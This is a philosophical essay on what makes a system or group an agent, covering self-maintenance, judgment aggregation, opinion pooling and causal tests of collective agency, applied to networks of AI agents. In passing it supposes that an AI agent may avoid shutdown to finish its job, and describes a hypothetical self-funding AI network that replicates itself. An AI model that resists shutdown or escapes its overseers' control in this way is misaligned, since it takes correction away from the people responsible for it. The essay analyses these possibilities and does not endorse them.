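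A defender could reply that only self-maintaining systems have goals, although not all their goals serve self-maintenance. But then self-maintenance no longer explains why defending the hive is the bee's own goal. Perhaps the explanation is how the bee's nervous system directs its behaviour, or the natural selection that shaped its ancestors. AI agents have rough counterparts to both in the software that directs their behaviour and the training that rewarded some results over others. If either of these makes a goal the bee's own, it is hard to see why an AI agent would also have to maintain itself to have goals of its own.

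### Steering without self-maintenance

Even if the argument is sound, it is about who owns a goal and does little to predict what a system will do. A thermostat resists interference in a small way when someone opens a window in winter, by keeping the heating on for longer. An AI agent with a job to finish may look for another route when someone blocks the first one. It may also avoid being shut down, since it can't finish the job while it is off. According to Jaeger and Barandiaran, an organism's goals come from its need to stay in existence, whereas the AI agent's reason to stay in existence would come from a goal someone gave it.

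This also limits the claim that a machine's apparent agency reflects its makers. The claim is plausible when the machine does what its makers wanted. But if a network pursued an emergent goal, that goal would not reflect its makers' aims, though it might reflect their carelessness. Soto and Sonnenschein themselves want the design and use of AI to be regulated whether or not machines can ever be agents. Self-maintenance probably matters more for the question of whether anything can be good or bad for the system itself.

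### Whether "biological agency" explains anything

All this assumes that bacteria have goals of their own. In *Biological agency*, a 2025 critique in the *Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, DiFrisco and Gawne call the idea "a concept without a research program". They criticize writers who claim that neither bodily mechanisms nor natural selection can explain agency. They argue that an organism's goals are simply outcomes that help it and its relatives to reproduce, such as finding a mate, and that organisms seek these outcomes because of past selection.

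Their best point is that anyone who explains behaviour by a goal needs evidence of the goal other than what the behaviour brings about. Otherwise the explanation is circular, as when we say that a cell moved to the food because it was seeking food, and that we know it was seeking food because it moved there.

DiFrisco also told Quanta Magazine (*Is Life Just Different?*, 2026) that nobody can test whether organisms devise their own goals, except in "cognitive subjects that can report on their own mental states". This would almost reverse the usual contrast between organisms and machines, because a bacterium can't report anything and an AI agent will readily describe its goals, though the description may be wrong.

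Ball's *A response to 'Biological agency'* accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error. Ball regards agency as something to be explained, not as a rival to explanations by mechanism or natural selection. Photosynthesis is real even though it consists of light absorption and electron transfer. Selection explains why foxes chase hares, but not whether a particular fox will chase one today or which way the hare will turn. These depend on hunger, terrain, past experience and much else, and a theory of agency would describe how an animal combines them into a decision. Ball thinks researchers can also detect the goal independently of the outcome, because circuits in the fox's brain govern the chase even when the hare escapes.

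Comparing agency to photosynthesis, though, makes agency seem better understood than it is. Biologists agree on what photosynthesis is and know how to measure it, but Quanta Magazine reported in July 2026 that there is not yet anything like a proper theory of agency.

Ball's defence of agency also gives little support for excluding machines. He would see goal-directedness in microscopic robots programmed to chase one another. He also sees it in a virus that preys on bacteria, although Soto and Sonnenschein deny that viruses are agents, since a virus can do nothing without a host cell. The robots are the better example, because such viruses drift into bacteria and don't chase them. Ball distinguishes genuine agency from the automatic execution of instructions, so he might not call the robots agents. Still, if we first observe agency and then try to explain it, self-maintenance could be only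 one way to produce it.

### Four conditions in place of one

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to supply the research programme that DiFrisco and Gawne found missing. They separate four conditions that other writers often treat as one:

- **Autonomy**, by which they mean self-maintenance. The system takes in matter and energy, but it makes and replaces the structures it needs in order to continue.
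- **Goal-directedness**, in a narrower sense than usual. The system tends towards conditions in which it can survive, and returns to them after a disturbance.
- **Agency**. The system changes how it deals with its surroundings in light of what might happen, and it does so through an internal organisation that it produces and revises itself.
- **Open-endedness**. The system can change what it is able to sense and do, and even what counts as success for it, so it isn't limited to choosing among fixed options.

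A cell that replaces its membrane maintains itself, and if it also restores its salt balance after a shock, it is goal-directed. An animal that stores food before winter is acting in light of a possible future. When a lineage evolves a new sense, what can matter to it changes, which is closer to open-endedness.

López-Díaz and Gershenson do not treat these conditions as successive steps toward agency. Chemists have made synthetic polymer compartments that grow and reproduce, but López-Díaz and Gershenson don't count them as full agents and expect them to show at most weak anticipation. By the same reasoning, a program wouldn't become an agent just by copying itself.

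They also propose ways to measure the conditions. One measure concerns "interpreters", which are whatever turns a signal into an effect. In a cell, molecular machinery reads the genes, and the genes in turn help to build that machinery. The measure is the share of a system's interpreters that the system provides for itself:

SCI = Σ WᵢPᵢFᵢ / Σ Wᵢ

Here Wᵢ measures how much interpreter i matters to the system's survival. Pᵢ is 1 if the system itself produces or maintains the interpreter, and 0 otherwise. Fᵢ is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between sensing and acting, and 0 otherwise. A cell should score high, while a thermostat scores 0 because a factory made all its parts.

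To detect anticipation, López-Díaz and Gershenson would check whether information about a system's internal state improves predictions of its future survival, beyond what can be predicted from its surroundings and immediate reactions. They would then disrupt that state and see whether the system acts less well. Both steps are needed because an internal state might predict the future without influencing what the system does. So far they have only proposed these measurements, and they leave the experimental testing of their theory to future work.

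On their account, a language model by itself does not qualify as an agent, because it does not make or maintain its hardware, energy supply, training or the standards by which it succeeds. But they don't require an agent to be made of living material. A model could become one component of a larger, embodied system that renewed the things it ran on. The candidate for agency would then be the whole system, not the model.

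They are equally cautious about groups, and don't think a city or an institution is an agent just because it can have a memory and make plans. Someone would have to show that it renews its own organisation at its own scale, that it has its own standard of survival, and that its ways of sensing and acting go beyond the agency of its members. They leave it to experiments to determine whether any social group meets these conditions.

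### A network that pays its own way

A hypothetical network of AI agents might sell its services, rent servers with the income, repair its own software, and start new copies when old ones fail. If it earned too little, it would cease to exist. Ali Hossaini, whom Soto and Sonnenschein credit with bringing the question of agency to AI, has warned about digital agents that reproduce themselves. This network would also support itself.

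Soto and Sonnenschein would presumably still exclude the network, because other people make its hardware. But no organism makes everything it needs. Animals, for example, don't make the oxygen they breathe. López-Díaz and Gershenson make a more useful distinction. An organism may take in matter and energy from outside, but it has to renew the structures that channel them, such as its enzymes and membranes. Electricity is roughly like food for the network, while the servers are more like enzymes, because the work happens in them. A network that rents all its servers therefore resembles a virus, which uses its host's machinery.

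One test they suggest is to interrupt a structure and see whether the system restores, replaces or works around it. The network could move to another server if one failed, but it could not build its own servers if every hosting company refused to host it.

The network's score would also depend on how much weight the servers were given. Suppose it had four interpreters that all passed the disruption test: the trained models, the code that connects them to tools, the rules for their messages, and the servers. If the network maintained everything except the servers, it would score 3/4 with equal weights, or 1/2 if the servers counted as much as the other three together. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that investigators have to make choices like this, and recommend repeating the analysis with different ones. The network would probably count as partly self-maintaining, which a simple division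 between organisms and machines does not allow for.

Barandiaran might be more generous, because he says governments really have agentive powers. A government raises taxes, buys what it needs and replaces the people who leave, but it doesn't make its own computers or grow its officials' food. If maintaining itself this way is enough to make a government an agent, then paying for servers should be enough for a network, unless it matters that a government's members are alive. In that case, whether a group is an agent would depend on what its members are as well as on whether it maintains itself.

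## The view that a group needs its own way of forming judgments

According to the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, a group such as a government or a company is an agent when it has beliefs and aims of its own, keeps them consistent, and acts on them. Their account does not depend on whether the group maintains itself.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List gives three conditions that apply to agents of any kind. An agent has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs, and states that represent how it would like things to be, which serve as its goals. It can also act on its surroundings to pursue those goals in line with those beliefs. For example, List goes to the kitchen because he wants tea and believes there is some there. A company might build a factory because it wants higher profits and expects demand to grow.

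People who happen to be walking down a street don't qualify as a group agent, because ascribing a goal to them as a group explains nothing about what they do. List also excludes striking workers and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. Even if they share intentions and achieve something together, the agents are still the individual people. A trade union is a better candidate than a group of strikers, because it has rules for setting its goals and can stick to a decision that many of its members opposed.

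List thinks some groups really are agents, mainly because social scientists can't otherwise explain how those groups behave. Economists treat firms as rational agents, and political scientists treated the United States and the Soviet Union that way during the Cold War. But perhaps "the company wants higher profits" just means that its managers do. The best answer to this objection comes from a simple problem about voting.

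### How a consistent group can disagree with its members

Suppose three people must each accept or reject P, Q, and "P and Q". List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, consider a case like this:

| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Member 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Member 3 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

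Every member is consistent, but a group that followed the majority on every question would contradict itself, since it would accept P and accept Q while denying that both are true. To answer all three questions consistently, the group has to go against the majority on at least one, either by accepting "P and Q" or by rejecting P or Q. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. P might be that a contract was valid, and Q that the defendant broke it. The defendant is liable only if both are true. The defendant wins if the judges vote directly on liability, but loses if they vote on P and Q separately and then apply the law.

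A group can even make a decision that no member supports. List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the device is effective, and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has two supporters, so if the workers vote on the claims separately, the company gives up the pay rise.

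A group could ignore such conflicts and decide each question separately, but it would then struggle to pursue any goal for long. List and Pettit's example is a political party that promises in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it must decide in September whether to cut other spending, its earlier promises limit what it can sensibly choose, whatever most members would now prefer.

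### Why no voting rule solves the problem

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider any rule for turning members' judgments into a group's judgments, and set three conditions. The rule must work for every combination of judgments the members could hold, provided each member is consistent and has a view on every proposition. It must treat all members equally. The group's view of each proposition must depend only on the members' views of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. If the group has to judge P, Q and "P and Q", no rule that meets these conditions can guarantee a complete and consistent set of views.

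Allowing some members more influence than others hardly helps. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, reports a later theorem by Pauly and van Hees, who dropped the condition of equal treatment and found that the only rules meeting the remaining conditions make one member a dictator. Majority voting is safe when a group has a single yes-or-no question to answer, or several unconnected ones. It can produce inconsistent judgments when the group votes on three or more propositions that can't all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can, such as P, Q, and "not both P and Q".

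Real groups stay consistent by giving up one of the conditions or by leaving some questions open. They can let a chairperson decide, or vote only on certain questions and deduce the rest, as the court does when it votes on P and Q.

A group can also require more than a simple majority. With three questions, its judgments will be consistent if it accepts only claims that more than two thirds of its members accept. Fewer than a third of the members then reject any one accepted claim, so at least one member accepts all of them. Since that member is consistent, the accepted claims are consistent too. But the group in the table would have no view on any question, because none of its majorities is larger than two thirds.

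The dilemma also disappears if the members' views are similar enough. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, on every question, those who accept are on one side and those who reject are on the other. With an odd number of members, the one in the middle always agrees with the majority, so the group adopts that person's views. The members in the table can't line up this way, because each is alone on one question and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

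Copies of one AI model that have read the same documents will probably agree on most things, so a group of them could be consistent without ever holding a view that its members don't share. The dilemma is more likely to arise among agents with different information or roles.

### More than a sum, without any mystery

A second committee might also vote on P and Q and deduce the rest, but have one member who accepts both claims and two who reject both. As in the table, one member out of three accepts "P and Q", but this committee rejects it, while the committee in the table accepts it. So we can't always work out a group's view on a proposition from its members' views on that proposition alone, but we can if we know everything the members think and the rule they use.

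A group's judgment can therefore be emergent in the sense that no member holds it, as with the decision to give up the pay rise. But anyone who knows the votes and the rule can quickly deduce the judgment, so it is much less surprising than the patterns in the Game of Life, which Bedau could discover only by running the simulation.

The same reasoning can apply to aims because, as List notes, accepting a proposition could mean wanting it to be true instead of believing it. But the workers' decision is more a new plan than a new ultimate aim, since it follows from standards about danger and pay that all three share. The dilemma shows that a group can choose something none of its members would choose. This is a step towards an emergent goal, but it doesn't show that a group can come to care about something that matters to none of its members.

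The dilemma also depends on all-or-nothing judgments. Suppose the group in the table averages its members' degrees of confidence, and each member is certain of their answers. The group then gives P a probability of 2/3, Q a probability of 2/3, and "P and Q" a probability of 1/3. These numbers are consistent, and each is the average of the members' confidence in that proposition. But if the group must answer yes or no to each question, and says yes to whatever is more likely than not, the contradiction comes back.

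### Combining members' probabilities

Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, imagine three climate experts who give an event probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With equal weights, their panel's probability is 0.5. When there are more than two possible states of the world, linear pooling is the only method under which the group adopts any opinion all its members share and its probability for each event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event.

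Even averaging can give a group a belief that none of its members has. Suppose one member thinks that rain and a train strike are each 90% likely tomorrow, another thinks each is 10% likely, and both think the two events are unrelated. The average probability of each event is 50%. The members put the probability of both happening at 81% and 1%, which average to 41%, but if the events were unrelated it would be 25%. A group that reasoned from these averages would raise its estimate of a strike from 50% to 82% on seeing rain, while neither member would change their estimate. Dietrich and List don't think groups should always preserve their members' judgments that two events are unrelated, since some of those judgments are accidental.

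Averaging is one method among many, and Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling*, conclude that no method suits every purpose. The main alternative here is logarithmic pooling, also called geometric pooling, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. If βᵢ is the weight of member i, and the weights sum to 1, then the group's probability for an outcome o is

linear: P(o) = Σ βᵢPᵢ(o)

logarithmic: P(o) = (1/Z) Π Pᵢ(o)^βᵢ

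where Z rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Under logarithmic pooling, any member with some weight can veto an outcome by giving it a probability of zero. Linear pooling is like choosing a member at random, in proportion to the weights, and letting that member decide.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, use these two methods to study how agents combine into larger agents. They model an agent as a set of probabilities for outcomes and treat the outcomes it considers likely as the ones it favours. This is an odd way to describe people, who often expect things they don't want, but it fits a language model better because the model's probabilities for the next word determine what it writes.

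Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing a restaurant and have equal weight:

| | Italian | Thai | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Ben | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 91.8% | 4.1% | 4.1% |

Lee and colleagues measure how well a set of probabilities suits Ann by the expected logarithm, under those probabilities, of the probability she herself gives to the outcome. Her score is −0.375 with her own probabilities, −0.417 with the linear pool and −0.360 with the logarithmic pool. Ben's scores are the same, so both lose slightly from linear pooling and gain slightly from logarithmic pooling.

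Lee and colleagues prove that, on this measure, linear pooling can never make one member better off without making another worse off. The same is true of logarithmic pooling when there are two members who disagree and only two possible outcomes. With three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit every member, but for some groups, no choice of weights makes this possible.

The formula for the benefit also implies that all members can gain only if the group's probabilities are more concentrated than each member's. In the example, Ann and Ben both gain because the group prefers Italian food, which they already liked best, slightly more strongly than either of them does.

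Pooling can also produce a favourite that was nobody's first choice. If Ann instead gives Thai 60%, Italian 39% and Indian 1%, and Ben swaps the Thai and Indian figures, the logarithmic pool gives Italian 72%. By Lee and colleagues' measure, both are much worse off than they would be alone. This is an ordinary compromise on everyone's second choice, although it looks more like a group with a goal of its own.

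This theory can describe a language model as a group of smaller agents, but that description is no evidence that the agents correspond to real parts of the model. Many models compute their final probabilities from scores for each possible next word, and if several components each contribute part of the score, adding their contributions amounts to logarithmic pooling. However, Lee and colleagues also prove that one can split any agent of this kind into as many different subagents as one likes, and they do not claim that the subagents correspond to real parts of a model.

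### Groups as a kind of artificial intelligence

List suggests that we can think of group agents as AI systems whose hardware is social instead of electronic. A company, like a computer program, takes in information from several sources, combines it according to rules, and revises its beliefs when it receives new information. List thinks that brains, computers and organisations can all support agency, whereas Soto and Sonnenschein tie agency to living material.

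He also points out that the attitudes of a company's members settle what the company thinks, while the attitudes of an AI system's designers only influence what the system does. A network of AI agents is like the company in this respect if the agents' own judgments settle what the network does. The discursive dilemma then applies to it directly.

Three AI agents might check whether a piece of software is ready for release, which requires that it both works and is secure. If their judgments follow the pattern in the first table, two of the three would hold the software back. But a coordinating program that takes separate majority votes on whether the software works and whether it is secure would release it. The programmer may have chosen that way of counting without thinking about cases like this.

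List compares groups with AI mainly because he is interested in responsibility. Almost two hundred people died when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in 1987. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, yet the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List argues that holding the company itself responsible might have closed this gap, and he expects similar gaps with AI. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can act morally or someone has agreed to take on the liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways of checking a system's quality.

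### Groups that coordinate by convention alone

Companies and courts have written procedures, but many groups rely on unwritten habits. List and Pettit's account would be too strict if it excluded all of these groups.

The view is right to exclude some conventions. Drivers who all keep to the right coordinate well, but as a group they don't believe or want anything. Other conventions are about what the group should accept. Suppose some agents share a message board and have fallen into the habit of letting a claim stand if most of them support it, unless it contradicts claims that already stand. With the three members in the first table, if P comes up first and Q second, both stand, and the group has to accept "P and Q". If "P and Q" comes up second instead, the majority rejects it, and the group then has to reject Q, although two of the three members accept it.

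This group stays consistent, and its views depend partly on the order in which the questions happened to come up. If it also has aims and acts on its views, it should qualify as an agent, since List's three conditions don't require anyone to have designed the procedure. An investigator could search a real message board, such as the one that about 1,200 OpenAI agents used in July 2026, for contradictory entries, and check whether the agents resolved the contradictions and then acted on the result.

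The account is less clear about very simple groups. An ant colony that becomes active when its nest gets too hot has something like a belief about temperature and a goal of avoiding heat. If that is enough for agency, the colony is an agent, and a thermostat probably is too. But the colony would not qualify if an agent must have many connected beliefs and keep them consistent, since it has only one question to settle. List doesn't draw an exact line. He says that agents can be very simple, but also that some limited AI systems may be better viewed as tools.

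Some groups that fail List's test would pass an easier one. Workers on strike might count as an agent on the view that a group is an agent whenever treating it as one predicts its behaviour. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* describes a case in which one can model two agents that share a goal as a single agent. Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026) contrasts List and Pettit's group agents with an account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research, in which individuals synchronise their intentions. A strike may need only synchronised intentions. Because strikers can shut down a factory without forming a group agent, a test for group agency is a poor test for whether a group of AI agents is dangerous.

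## The view that a group is an agent when treating it as one predicts its behaviour

Someone who knows nothing about the individual workers in a strike can assume that "the strikers" want higher pay and predict that they will go back to work if the employer offers it. The strikers may not be a group agent by List and Pettit's standard, but the prediction can be made anyway.

The idea that being predictable in this way is enough for agency comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes several ways to predict what something will do. One can start from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. It is often easier to assume that it will work as designed, which is how most people predict when an alarm clock will ring, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. One can also treat the thing as a rational agent, which Dennett calls taking the intentional stance.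 This means working out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett thinks that anything whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way really has beliefs and desires.

Suppose someone phones home to say that the boss is coming to dinner, and agrees to pick up some wine on the way. Anyone who overhears can predict that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. Dennett imagines Martians who could predict the same thing by calculating the path of every particle. He thinks that if they saw only particles, they would miss what many different physical movements have in common. For example, a stockbroker can order 500 shares with countless different movements of the fingers and vocal cords, and the market will respond in the same way to all of them.

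The intentional stance makes no assumptions about what is inside a system, so it can apply to a group that has no voting procedure and doesn't maintain itself. But "treating it as an agent predicts its behaviour" is vague. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, by Frederik Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond, replaces it with a mathematical test. The test requires a definition of an agent and a way to tell whether a simple description of a system is faithful to a more detailed one.

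### Agents as things that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition. It stops the water as well as anything could, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would count as an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

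The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right and a 10% chance of being on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips in the wrong direction a quarter of the time. If it steps right, it gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the floor were icier and the mouse slipped three quarters of the time, it would do better to step left, because it would usually end up on the right. A mouse that knew about the ice and changed its step accordingly would be an agent.

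*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) develops the causal game, a diagram for describing situations like this. It shows what influences what, which parts are decisions, and what each agent wants. A "mechanised" version also includes the rules that govern each part of the situation, such as how slippery the ice is and how the mouse chooses its step. One can then ask how the mouse's rule would change if the other rules did.

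Call the settings of all the other rules the context, c. Let U be the agent's utility, a number that measures how well an outcome serves its goal, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen. The agent's rule π is a best response if no alternative rule π′ would do better in that context:

E[U | π, c] ≥ E[U | π′, c]

In the main version of their test, Jørgensen and colleagues count something as an agent with a particular goal if its rule is a best response in every context. It is a non-trivial agent if its rule also leads to different behaviour in at least two contexts, c and c′, even when it receives the same inputs:

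P(action | inputs, c) ≠ P(action | inputs, c′)

A mouse that can see the cheese and always steps towards it is following one rule, even though it goes left on some days and right on others. It counts as non-trivial only if the rule itself would change, for example if the ice became more slippery.

### When a simple model is faithful to a detailed one

Medical researchers once thought that total cholesterol in the blood affected the risk of heart disease. Some experiments found that raising it made heart disease more likely, and others found the opposite. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, explain that the total includes two kinds of cholesterol, one harmful and one protective. Two diets can raise the total equally and have opposite effects on the heart, so a model that includes only the total can't predict what a diet will do.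 Temperature is a much better summary of a gas. A litre contains about 10²² molecules, but one can predict how heating it will affect its pressure without tracking any of them.

A simple model that passes this kind of test is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) describes the test as a comparison between two ways of predicting the effect of a change. One can make the change in the detailed model and then summarise the result, or one can make the corresponding change directly in the simple model. The answers must agree for every change under consideration. For causal games, Jørgensen and colleagues write this as

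P(τ(V) | y) = P(V* | ω(y))

Here V stands for the variables of the detailed model and V* for those of the simple one. The function τ translates detailed outcomes into simple ones, and ω translates a change y in the detailed model into a change in the simple one. The two models must also agree when nobody changes anything.

A group is then a collective agent if a model that treats it as one agent agrees in this way with a model that includes its members. The single-agent model must do more than match the group's past behaviour, because total cholesterol might also have matched the rate of heart disease as long as nobody changed their diet.

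### A pair that pursues what neither member does

Many AI systems that learn from rewards have two parts, an actor and a critic, and neither maximises the true reward. The critic predicts how much reward each possible action would bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest prediction. The actor's utility is Y, the critic's prediction for the chosen action. The critic's utility is −(R − Y)², where R is the reward that actually follows, so the critic does best by predicting accurately, whether the reward is large or small.

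Suppose such a system controls a delivery robot that can take the main road or a back road. It arrives on time 80% of the time on the main road and 30% of the time on the back road. It receives a reward of 1 with 90% probability if it is on time and 10% probability if it is late. The critic predicts an average reward of 0.74 for the main road and 0.34 for the back road, so the actor chooses the main road. Roadworks then reduce on-time arrivals by the main road to 20%. The critic lowers its prediction for that road to 0.26, and the actor switches to the back road.

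A single agent that wanted the reward and knew about the roadworks would have switched too. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the actor-critic pair and the single agent choose the same action whatever these probabilities are. The model with one reward-maximising agent is therefore a valid abstraction of the model with two agents that aren't maximising the reward.

This solves a puzzle that Kenton and colleagues had discussed. A standard method uses a diagram to work out what a single agent has an incentive to influence. When applied to the actor and the critic, the method suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state of the world, such as whether the robot is on time. Yet the system as a whole plainly acts to influence it. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that one could also draw the pair as a single agent, which does have this incentive, and the proof shows why that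 drawing is legitimate. Anyone who checked the parts of an AI system one at a time for unwanted aims could therefore miss an aim that the parts have together.

However, the designer built the pair to maximise the reward, so the reward is not an emergent goal, even though neither member pursues it. The result also requires the critic to be right about both roads, although its utility depends only on its prediction for the road the robot takes. If the critic wrongly predicted 0.2 for the main road before the roadworks, the actor would take the back road every time and the critic would have no incentive to correct its mistake. Both would be playing best responses, but the pair would not be maximising the reward.

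### Why a shared goal is not enough

Two agents with exactly the same goal do not always count as one agent. Suppose each of them chooses 0 or 1. Each receives 2 points if both choose 1, 1 point if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If both are choosing 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. A single agent that controlled both choices would always choose 1 for both. The two-agent model therefore has two stable outcomes and the single-agent model has only one, so the models are not equivalent.

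The pair does act as the single agent would if each member chooses as though the other will see its choice and adapt to it. On that assumption, choosing 1 leads the other to choose 1 too, so both choose 1. Whether the pair is a collective agent therefore depends on how its members reason as well as on what they want.

Kenton and colleagues' earlier method would not detect this difference. When a human and a robot share a utility, the method attributes all their decisions to one agent, which Kenton and colleagues regard as a mistake and hope to correct. The difference could matter for groups of AI agents, because copies of one model with identical instructions may still settle on a poor arrangement that no copy can improve alone. But Jørgensen and colleagues note that AI agents may interact with copies of themselves or have access to each other's parameters, and that kinds of reasoning other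 than best response may be relevant to them.

### Countries that vote on pollution

Jørgensen and colleagues also tested how well their approach works when the simple model is only approximately right. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. If q is the country's own pollution and Q is the world total, a citizen's utility is

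U = aq − bq² − dQ²

so each citizen wants some pollution at home but dislikes pollution worldwide. The numbers a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. The experimenters then lowered a for various citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and recomputed the votes.

They tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent, with a utility of the same form as a citizen's. A neural network learned from 1,000 simulated changes how to translate changes in the citizens' preferences into changes in the countries' preferences. The baseline for comparison was to predict that pollution would stay as it was before the change. These were the average errors on 500 further changes, added up over the five countries:

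| Voting rule | Countries as agents | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country chooses the level of pollution that maximises the sum of their utilities. That sum has the same form as the country's utility, so in this case the country is exactly an agent whose goal is its citizens' total welfare. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. There is no exact formula for this, but the middle vote evidently shifts in a regular enough way for the network to learn.

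Under the random dictator rule, one citizen drawn at random decides for the whole country. Each dictator is perfectly rational, but the next one may want something different, so the country has no lasting goal from which to predict its behaviour. If one dictator ruled permanently, the country would behave exactly like one agent with the dictator's goal, but there would be no synergy among its citizens because one person's preferences would settle everything. A group can therefore count as a collective agent under this test even when one member controls the rest.

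The percentages probably exaggerate how much it helps to think of countries as agents. The baseline, which predicts no change, is easy to beat. The model is also flexible enough that, for any pollution levels, some set of country preferences would produce them. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from the network. A better baseline would be a similar network that predicted pollution directly, without using the countries' preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as an illustration and a proof of concept, and it clearly shows that the same citizens can form something like an agent under one rule and not under another.

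### What parts with fixed rules cannot form

The same mathematics can show that a group is at most a trivial agent. Proposition 16 of *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* states that this is so whenever three conditions hold. First, every part follows a fixed rule, which may respond to the part's inputs but stays the same whatever happens to the rules governing everything else. Second, the simple model preserves all the information in the parts' inputs. Third, every change one could make in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

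The proof compares any two contexts. The parts follow the same rules in both, so they do the same things when they receive the same inputs. Because the simple model keeps all the information about the inputs, the whole also does the same thing in both contexts when its inputs are the same. But a non-trivial agent must behave differently in some pair of contexts despite receiving the same inputs, so the whole cannot be one.

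This result applies only if the description of the whole includes everything that its parts take in. Descriptions of cells never do this. A biologist says that there is food to the left of the bacterium, not where each molecule of food is. So the result does not rule out a cell being a non-trivial agent, even though the molecules it is made of always obey the same physical laws.

Whether a thermostat counts as a non-trivial agent can depend on which of its inputs we list. Suppose a thermostat senses both the temperature of the room and whether it is connected to a heater or a cooler. Its fixed rule is to switch a heater on when the room is cold and a cooler on when the room is hot. If we list both inputs, the rule never changes, so the thermostat isn't a non-trivial agent. If we list only the temperature and treat the connected device as part of the context, the thermostat's response to a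 cold room reverses when someone replaces the heater with a cooler. It then looks as if it adapts when its actions have different effects, and it can count as a non-trivial agent with the goal of a comfortable room.

An ordinary thermostat would not adapt in this way, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process of designing it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They treat most systems trained by rewards the same way, because the system's rule is frozen after training and only the training process would adapt. Language-model agents are harder to classify. Their weights are frozen too, but they may act differently as soon as they are told about a change in ordinary language. Whether this is a new rule or an old rule with a new input depends on how one models what they read.

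Proposition 16 therefore leaves two ways for a whole to be a non-trivial agent. Some of its parts may change their rules, or the description of the whole may leave out some of what the parts take in. This is compatible with weak emergence, since someone who knew every detail could still deduce what the whole would do. But whether something is an agent can then depend on how one describes it.

### Whether any behaviour fits some goal

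Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that one can explain any system's behaviour by some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The simplest such goal is a utility that is the same whatever happens, since everything a system does is then a best response.

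Dennett considered the same problem with the lectern he was speaking from. If we say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, we correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett replies that we already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Jørgensen and colleagues likewise accept that anything can count as an agent with a constant utility, but they argue that such a utility makes no false predictions only because it makes no real ones. They require a non-trivial agent to change its behaviour in some context, which excludes rocks and lecterns.

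This requirement is too weak by itself. A door hinge that stiffens in damp weather responds differently to the same push when the weather changes. If its utility is constant, every response is a best response, so the hinge meets the definition of a non-trivial agent. To exclude it, the definition must also require a goal that rules out some of the system's possible responses. Stating the goal before testing the system would also guard against choosing a goal to fit the behaviour, as in Dennett's example of the lectern.

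Similar goals are harder to tell apart. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse that heads for some cheese wants cheese in general, this particular piece, or just something to stave off hunger. An experimenter can rule out some of these possibilities by swapping the cheese for other food, but others will always remain. Likewise, two goals might fit everything a group of AI agents has done so far but lead to very different behaviour in a new situation, when a correct prediction would matter most.

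### Whether agency is only in the description

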